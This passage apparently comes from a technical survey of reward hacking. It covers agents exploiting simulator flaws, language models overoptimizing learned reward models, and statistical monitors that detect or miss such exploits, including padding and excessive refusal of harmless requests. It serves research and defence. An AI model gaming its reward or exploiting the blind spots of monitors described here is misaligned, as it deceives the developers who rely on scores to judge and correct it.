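Kadian and colleagues attribute the poor prediction largely to agents that had learned to exploit sliding, but the table supports a weaker claim. Six of the agents had trained without sliding and so could not have learned the exploit, yet turning sliding on still raised their scores by 0.13 on average, because it helps any agent that bumps into things. For the three that had trained with sliding, the average difference was 0.20. In a larger set of simulated homes and offices, the corresponding figures were 0.17 and 0.27. The groups are small and also differ in motor noise, but it looks as though sliding would have caused most of the inflation even if no agent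 had learned to exploit it, and learned exploitation added the rest.

### Reality as a second evaluator

The real room was a useful check because it had different flaws from the simulator. Sliding raised scores only in the simulator, so subtracting the real-room score from the simulator score measured the gap between proxy and true scores.

The real scores were still estimates. The robot's position was uncertain by about 7 centimetres, which matters because success meant stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. The researchers also ended any trip with more than 40 collisions to protect the robot. Real trials are slow, so studies rarely run many. *PolaRiS* (2025), a study of simulated robot evaluation, uses 20 real trials per policy in each environment, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) says that it is very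 hard to recreate simulated scenes in the real world accurately and without human bias.

An optimizer can also exploit the physical world. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to configure a real circuit as an oscillator, a device that produces a steady wave. The score rewarded a signal that looked stable over two milliseconds. One circuit scored nearly perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The search had built a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The experiment used no simulator, and again only a second instrument with different weaknesses revealed the exploit.

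### When the simulator is simply wrong

A simulator can give an inaccurate score to a policy that doesn't exploit it, so a gap between simulation and reality doesn't prove exploitation. One of the agents that estimated depth from colour images scored 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 in the real room. Its simulated score was the same with sliding on or off, so sliding can't explain the gap. All three agents of this type scored lower in the sliding-free simulator than in reality, perhaps because the depth estimator worked less well on rendered images. Poor scans also make simulated scores less predictive of real ones. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in the replica's surfaces, the SRCC fell by 23%.

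In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a clear case of simulator error without exploitation. A robot arm places a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres, and corrects the overlap in a single step by throwing the can out at up to 22 metres per second. The benchmark then records a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, and they can't have learned an exploit because they don't learn.

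To separate the policy's errors from the engine's, Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions exactly and, just before the can flew out, changed only the limit on how fast the engine pushes overlapping objects apart. Across five tasks with thin-walled containers, this turned 21 of one policy's 40 failures involving such an ejection into successes. It made no difference to 133 episodes without an ejection. The researchers then repaired the calculation that produced the false overlaps, and the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. The repair also brought the simulated ranking of five policies into line with their ranking on a real robot, which the original engine had not matched.

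Changing the suspected feature and rescoring the same behaviour can identify exploitation in the same way. If an agent's score falls when sliding is turned off, the score depended on sliding. But the change must leave the rest of the task intact. When Zhou and colleagues kept their speed limit on for whole episodes instead of a fraction of a second, success on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%. Only 2 of the 20 original episodes had contained an ejection, so exploitation could not explain most of the fall.

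Rescoring also doesn't show whether training with the flaw made an agent worse at the real task. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) examines sliding again, using agents that look for the place shown in a photograph. Some published navigation code still leaves sliding on. The table gives success rates for a small agent trained from scratch and for a larger one whose vision system had already learned to compare camera positions.

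| Agent | Trained and tested with sliding | Same agent, sliding off | Trained and tested without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | 83.6% | 54.6% | 31.7% |
| Larger, pre-trained vision | 90.5% | 59.5% | 81.7% |

Both agents lost about 30 percentage points when sliding was off. The small agent still did much better than its counterpart trained without sliding, while the larger agent did much worse than its counterpart. Monaci and colleagues suggest that the small agent's counterpart kept getting stuck during training and so rarely saw the goal. Sliding let the small agent practise recognising the goal, a skill that partly carried over to moving without sliding. The larger agent already had that skill and mostly learned to rely on sliding.

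The search for simulator errors also tests whether one detector works everywhere. Zhou and colleagues flag any object that starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch could explain, using the same thresholds for every task. Human raters agreed with 37 of 40 alarms on the can-and-basket task, but on two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the alarms they checked were real errors. The rule lost most of its precision in new simulated scenes, even though it is based on basic mechanics.

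### Better predictions and harder tests

Simulated scores can now predict real ones closely. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates on three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the physics engine with a neural network, reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies on a real-world leaderboard.

As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation can be high even when the average scores differ. A simulator that added 0.2 to every policy's real score would still have a perfect correlation with reality. This does no harm when the aim is to pick the best policy, but the correlation would not reveal an exploit that all the policies share. *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the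 simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. The result is zero whenever the order is right, so this measure also misses a shared exploit.

A low correlation between simulated and real results can be harmless. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.05 across paired trials of a policy that succeeded in 98% of real trials and 93% of simulated ones. The policy failed so rarely that there was very little variation to correlate.

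The policies in these comparisons mostly learned by imitating demonstrations, so their training didn't reward them for exploiting the simulator's flaws. A simulator that ranks such policies correctly may still mislead an engineer who trains a policy inside it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports this problem with a four-legged robot. The simulator was a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. Singh trained policies in a published version of the network and in three rebuilt versions, then tested the policies in a separate physics engine.

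The policies from the rebuilt versions earned simulated scores of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 but fell in every test episode. The policy from the published version scored only 2.07 and fell in 10% of episodes. The rebuilt versions had learned from about 160 seconds of walking with no falls, so they almost never predicted one. The simulated states and commands of the failed policies were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a published policy known to walk. The ratio was 1.9 for the policy that usually stayed upright. Like the occupancy measures in *Correlated Proxies*, this distance measures where a policy goes and requires a trusted policy for comparison.

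More accurate predictions didn't solve the problem. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published network on data from the test engine. All of them predicted the robot's motion better over one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Singh also ran the published policy inside each simulator and measured how well it followed its commands, which was a much better guide than eight-step accuracy to which simulators produced better policies. Polynomaly also used a trusted policy, but to judge other policies rather than to check the evaluator before training against it.

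## Language models trained against a learned reward model

Singh's simulators were neural networks that had learned from data. Chatbot developers also rely on learned evaluators, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r and estimates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

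$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 73%. An optimizer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's score is the proxy, and the true score is what people would think of the answers.

### A larger model in place of human raters

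Studying what happens as an optimizer raises the proxy score requires true scores for a very large number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The paper calls this the "gold" model and defines its scores as the true scores.

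The researchers sampled pairs of answers from a language model, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n selection and, separately, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Because adding a constant to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

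### The rise and fall of the gold score

With both optimizers, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between optimizers and between proxies. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and b sets how quickly that improvement slows and then reverses with further optimization.

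The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b). It returns to its starting value at d = a/b, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) with a value of b exp(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), e (about 2.72) times the peak distance.

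The table gives one example each for best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) and reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.5). The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.35 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.24 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
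| 5 | 25 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | −3.53 | 0 |

In the best-of-n column, the peak corresponds to about 1,400 draws per prompt. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion draws, which is too many to be practical. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences, because its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n.

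Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, a divergence of about 10, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from the early part of each run to the later part, but the researchers had already seen the later part when they chose it. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

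Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, the peak is very sensitive to b. Cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, which nearly triples the KL divergence. A developer who used coefficients from another system could therefore stop training far too early or far too late.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and in Pan and colleagues' simulators, larger networks often exploited flaws that smaller ones did not.

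### The proxy score past the peak

The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have concluded that training was going well. The developer also couldn't have detected exploitation from a change in the shape of the proxy curve, because that requires an accurate description of a normal curve. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fit the proxy scores well, even when they used the gold scores. The proxy score looked roughly linear in d, but the curve bends slightly, and the formulas they tried underestimated it at large distances.

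KL divergence is easier to monitor because it requires no scores, but the experiment is evidence against applying one safe limit everywhere, even though OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes KL divergence as measuring "how much optimization we have done". Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to worsen it. The true difference may be even larger, because *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula for the divergence of best-of-n gives only an upper bound.

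A KL limit that works for one model may not work for another, even when both are trained with the same optimizer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes with an algorithm that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the starting policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models reached without collapsing immediately.

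During training, many developers lower the proxy score by a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved and not on the strength of the penalty. But penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones that had moved the same distance. Two policies could therefore have the same gold score but different gaps between proxy and gold, so the gap alone does not determine the quality of the work.

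These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. The gold score for a single prompt can jump around, as it did for a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The answers below had the highest proxy score among the draws.

| Draws | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
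| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Someone who audited only this riddle at 10, 100 and 30,000 draws would see the gold score collapse and then recover. Detecting the average decline requires true scores for many prompts.

### Why bell-curve error predicts no decline

The simple model of regressional Goodhart treats the proxy score as the true score plus independent error. It explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, but not the fall in the gold score.

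Let X be the true score and Z an independent error, both following bell curves centred on zero, and let P = X + Z be the proxy. To predict X from P, look for a fraction c such that the remainder, X − cP, has no correlation with P. The covariance of X − cP with P is Var(X) − c(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero when c = Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). For variables that jointly follow a bell curve, zero correlation implies independence, so learning P tells us nothing about the remainder, whose average stays at zero. The average true score among answers with proxy score p is therefore cp. Allowing for averages other than zero gives

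$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid P=p] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(p-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true score has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.8. A larger error variance makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so the average true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

The gold score in the experiment fell, so the proxies' errors can't all have been of this kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's scores become less reliable as optimization moves the answers away from those it was trained on. They attribute the slower initial rise of the gold score to random error. This division is an interpretation of the two coefficients, and the experiment did not test it separately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that independent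 error can also stop the true score from improving if extreme errors are common enough.

The gap between the proxy and the true score is a weak signature on its own, because it widens under bell-curve error even as the work improves. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simpler case in which the proxy equals the true score plus a constant. The gap can then be arbitrarily large, yet whatever raises the proxy also raises the true score. A monitor would have to track whether the true score itself was rising or falling.

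### Training without a separate reward model

Perhaps a separate reward model is to blame, in which case removing it should remove the decline. Direct alignment methods do without one and train the policy on the preference pairs themselves. In the best known of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), an answer's implicit score is

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})},$$

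where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to the answer. Training adjusts the new policy until these implicit scores predict the recorded preferences. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. Their true score was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

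The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, just as the gold score had. Many of the loosely constrained runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The formula d(a − b ln d) fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so these data support a rise and fall but only weakly constrain the curve's exact shape. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

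The usual training metrics were of little use as a warning. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit scores in predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no more informative.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, and two raters have compared the first two and disagreed about which is better. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives each of them 50% as for one that gives each of them 1% and puts the other 98% on the third answer, which no rater has seen and which could be nonsense.

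### How far preference data can take a policy

More comparisons would leave fewer answers unrated. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences barely better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold score, but they found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule for the best gain a policy can achieve. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the policy's KL divergence from the reference, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

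Their theory treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The highest of N draws lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average when N is large. Picking it out costs a KL divergence of about ln N, so a budget of K buys a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, because a policy can only pick out good answers among those it has learned something about, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Together the two limits give

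$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and there are 300,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 8.7. A budget of 4 allows a gain of up to 2.8, and a budget of 8.7 allows up to 4.2, but any larger budget adds nothing. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7.

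Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, grouped the answers into 300,000 pairs for comparison, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-N selection with many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. They compared formulas for the relation between this peak and M using R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for.

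| Formula for the peak gain, smallest proxy | R² |
|---|---|
| Square root of ln M | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| Square root of M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The proposed rule had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method. In the noisy versions, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons the square root of ln M grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost linear in ln M. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but plain ln M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

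The rule is less useful for detection. It puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict the fall when a flawed proxy is optimized too far. It also depends on p, which nobody has measured, so a developer can use it to decide how fast the KL budget may grow with the data but not where to set it. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by consulting the gold model. They also only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model, so the rule is untested on policies altered by training.

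Developers can also collect comparisons in rounds, training a new reward model each time on the current policy's answers. If a and b stayed the same in every round, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would add b·d·ln k to the final gold score under the reinforcement learning formula. In the earlier example, three rounds would raise the gold score at d = 5 from 0.98 to 3.72. When *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model, overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared.

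### Where the curve takes another shape

The true score often rises and then falls, but not always, even for best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the average true score changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Which one occurs depends on where the good answers lie in the proxy's ranking. Suppose the bottom half of answers by proxy score are worth 0, the next 45% are worth 1, and the top 5% are exploits worth 0. With n draws, the average true score is the probability that the selected answer falls in the middle band, or 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. It rises from 0.45 with one draw to 0.75 with four, then falls to 0.60 with ten and 0.08 with fifty. If the middle band is instead worth 0 and the rest is worth 1, the average true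 score falls from 0.55 with one draw to 0.25 with four, then rises to 0.92 with fifty. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them could distinguish the two.

Khalaf and colleagues found several of these patterns in practice. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, then applied best-of-n to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. In some cases, they made a quarter of the labels noisy. The hump was clearest when the proxy had little data or noisy labels. In other runs the true score declined from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. Their experiment followed the design of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which had reported that the true score improves at first and then often declines.

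The hump also appears outside the original experiment. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with a different family of models and with a dataset of conversations. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained for legal reasoning with GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. In that case the policy had switched to a different kind of output, so the decline was not only a loss of ability.

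In robotics, the true score may not fall. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies trained on scores from a model that judges images. As training went on, the robots succeeded at their tasks more often, but one kind of mistake also became more common. A monitor that checked only for a drop in the overall success rate would have missed this increase.

The language-model results also warrant caution because a gold model resembles its proxies more than a human rater does, so it may share errors with them that people would notice. Gao and colleagues add that human labels can differ from what people really want, which is a second source of exploitation that no gold model can measure.

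Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a warning sign that can be computed without a true score. Their reward model scores answers on three dimensions, which roughly separate helpfulness from verbosity, accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. During training, a monitor computes how much of the variation among answers falls on each dimension and measures the KL divergence of these shares from their starting values. If the shares start out equal and one grows to 80% while the others shrink to 10% each, the divergence is 0.46. When the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the program gives the dominant dimension less weight and holds the policy closer to the reference policy.

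An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 41.9% for the same model trained with GRPO and a single-score reward model. This comparison tests the whole training method, so it doesn't establish the precision or recall of the alarm. The shares could also shift because a model really improved on its weakest dimension. And since the dimensions come from one set of human preferences, a monitor for code or robots would need a new reward model and probably a new threshold.

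## Outlying scores and outlying responses

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the average proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. But an average doesn't show whether individual answers were unusual. An exploit might stand out as a single answer with an extraordinary score, or as an answer unlike any the model gave before training. Whether extraordinary scores occur depends partly on how often the evaluator makes very large errors.

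### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the share of values that exceed some high level x. A bell curve has a light tail, which shrinks so fast that extreme values almost never occur. Adult heights are like this, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, which means that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X>x)=\infty \quad \text{for every } s>0.$$

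Incomes are closer to this pattern, since a few people earn thousands of times the average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, treats the proxy score as the true score plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true score is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, with almost no gain in true score.

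One such policy makes the answers whose errors exceed a high threshold t more likely, all by the same factor, and makes every other answer slightly less likely. For example, if the error under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, the average error is 2 and the errors above t average 2t.

| Threshold t | Answers above t, reference policy | Answers above t, new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
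|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0017 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in a million | 2,000 | 0.00003 |

In each successive row, the exploits become rarer, but their errors grow faster than their frequency falls, so the average error rises while the divergence shrinks towards zero. A light-tailed true score can barely change at such small divergences.

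This cannot happen if the errors follow a bell curve, because the gain is then at most σ√(2K), as described earlier. A rise of 20 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

A monitor based on KL divergence would miss the exploitation in the table. A monitor based on scores could catch it, because a single exploit has an enormous score, but only if the answers it checked included an exploit. A random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of containing an exploit from the second row and a 0.1% chance of containing one from the third.

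Heavy tails also make it hard to set a threshold for alarms. If honest scores follow a bell curve, the quartile rule that Shihab and colleagues use flags about one in a million of them. If they follow the 1/t² pattern, it flags about one in twenty. Some honest scores have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits should include rare, very large gains and losses. Capping the agent's score would remove the outliers, but the agent would then have no reason to care about those gains and losses.

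### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail their scores have. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling, also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot. The researchers compared the scores with a bell curve and an exponential distribution. They also applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail shrinks.

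The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chatbot's responses looked roughly bell-shaped. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The chatbot's responses are the more relevant test because training starts from a policy that writes sensible text.

Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, while the chatbot's answers averaged 0.33. The chatbot would almost never have produced that sequence. A policy that gave it as an answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average score would be only 0.02 higher. Best-of-n selection raises the average score far more at the same KL divergence.

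This evidence favours light tails but isn't conclusive. The researchers measured the tails of the scores, which usually but not always match the tails of the errors, and they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Light tails don't rule out exploitation either. The paper proves that the true score can rise without limit under light-tailed errors, but the proof assumes that the error is independent of the true score. In an example adapted from the paper, true scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores answers perfectly unless their true score lies between −1 and 1, in which case it adds an error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 2. These errors have a light tail and average zero at every true score. Yet nearly all of the highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so the average true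 score never passes 1, however strictly an optimizer selects.

Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true score explains why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though they acknowledge that those reward models may have had heavier tails. If dependence is the explanation, a policy could exploit a reward model through many moderately overrated answers, none with an abnormal score.

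### Outliers inside a reward model

An answer with an ordinary score may still be unusual in other ways. Before scoring an answer, a reward model converts the text into a long list of numbers called an internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) looks for exploits among answers whose representations lie far from those of normal answers.

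Their reward model, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck, which forces the representation to leave out whatever doesn't help to predict human preferences. If X is the pair of answers that a person compares, S the representation and Y the person's choice, training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y).$$

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the choice. The second penalises any other information about the answers, with strength β. InfoRM should therefore reward detail but not the length that often comes with it, and policies trained on it did write shorter answers.

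To decide whether an answer is an outlier, Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance D, where

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

Here s is the answer's representation, and the average μ and covariance matrix Σ come from answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. The distance accounts for normal answers varying more in some directions than in others. For example, if normal answers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in two uncorrelated dimensions, an answer one unit from the average has a distance of 1 if it differs only in the first dimension and 10 if it differs only in the second.

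If ordinary answers follow a bell curve in every direction, statistical theory gives the share that lies beyond any distance. With two dimensions, 1% have a squared distance above 9.21. Miao and colleagues flag answers beyond the 1% level and measure the severity of exploitation by the share of answers flagged. They first discard the most outlying ordinary answers so that the rest fit a bell curve better. This shrinks the estimated spread, so the rule may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers.

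The researchers tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as an exploit if it was too cautious, off-target, padded or repetitive. The exploits lay much farther from the pre-training answers than the trained models' other answers did. When they trained policies on a standard reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the policies' win rates fell late in training.

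Penalising the distance during training also helped. On a test of helpfulness, a Llama 2 policy trained on InfoRM with this penalty won 66% of comparisons and lost 10% against a policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On a test of harmlessness, it won 43% and lost 16%. GPT-4 both labelled the exploits and judged these comparisons, so the results depend heavily on GPT-4's labels and verdicts, and any exploit it missed would have counted as honest.

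Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis in the internal space of a standard reward model, where the answers were more scattered and the outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. They conclude that their measure applies only inside InfoRM. This negative result is the most important one for a general signature. Even inside InfoRM, the choice of distance mattered. Straight-line distance left exploits and honest answers heavily overlapping, and cosine distance, which compares only directions, was close to zero for nearly everything.

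Exploits are therefore not statistically abnormal in any general sense. A standard reward model's representation may encode an answer's topic, format and style, and an honest answer can be unusual in any of these. An outlier is informative only after someone has removed most of the irrelevant variation, and deciding what is irrelevant requires knowing what people want. InfoRM gets this knowledge from human comparisons.

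A developer can use the measure without replacing an existing evaluator, since Miao and colleagues used InfoRM to examine policies trained on standard reward models. The 15 datasets are also good evidence that it works for many kinds of chatbot prompt. But a monitor for traffic control or compilers would need a new network, trained on comparisons of traffic policies or compilers. It would also work only if genuine improvements stayed close to the old behaviour, as they did in these chatbots but might not on the highway ramp.

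### Features that stand out in known exploits

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use two models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, to work out what training must have rewarded. They don't need access to the evaluator.

In the first stage, a network sees one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, all to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score R and learns to pick out the trained model's answer, using the probabilities

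$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network gives it a probability of 65%. Answers that became more likely during training get high scores, so R is a reconstruction of the proxy score. In five tests with known reward models, the reconstructed and actual scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

The second stage uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of simpler patterns called features. It splits the score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active in any one answer. One feature might respond to refusal phrases, and another to needless caveats.

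The third stage looks for features that contribute unusually much to the scores of known exploits. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues take its average contribution in those exploits, subtract its average in ordinary answers, and divide by its standard deviation in ordinary answers. They flag the feature if this index is above 2 and the feature raises the score. Suppose a refusal feature normally contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contributes 0.6 in the exploits. Its index is 2.5, so they flag it. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of only 0.4, even though it contributes more to the score.

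The total contribution of the flagged features then serves as a detector. The table compares its AUROC with those of the proxy score and of a simple rule designed for each kind of exploit, such as answer length for padding.

| Kind of exploit | Proxy score | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimization | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padded answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
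| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The proxy score's results directly test whether exploits have abnormally high scores. Exploits tend to score higher than honest answers, but honest answers still outrank them about 30% of the time. The flagged features distinguish exploits from honest answers much better than the proxy score does. These features also seem to have caused some of the exploitation, since penalising them during training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

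A permutation test, which recomputes the index for randomly chosen ordinary answers, confirmed that the flagged features were very unlikely to stand out by chance. But the test can't rule out every other explanation. For example, if the known exploits came mostly from prompts about dangerous subjects, a feature that responds to those subjects would stand out even if the policy wasn't exploiting it.

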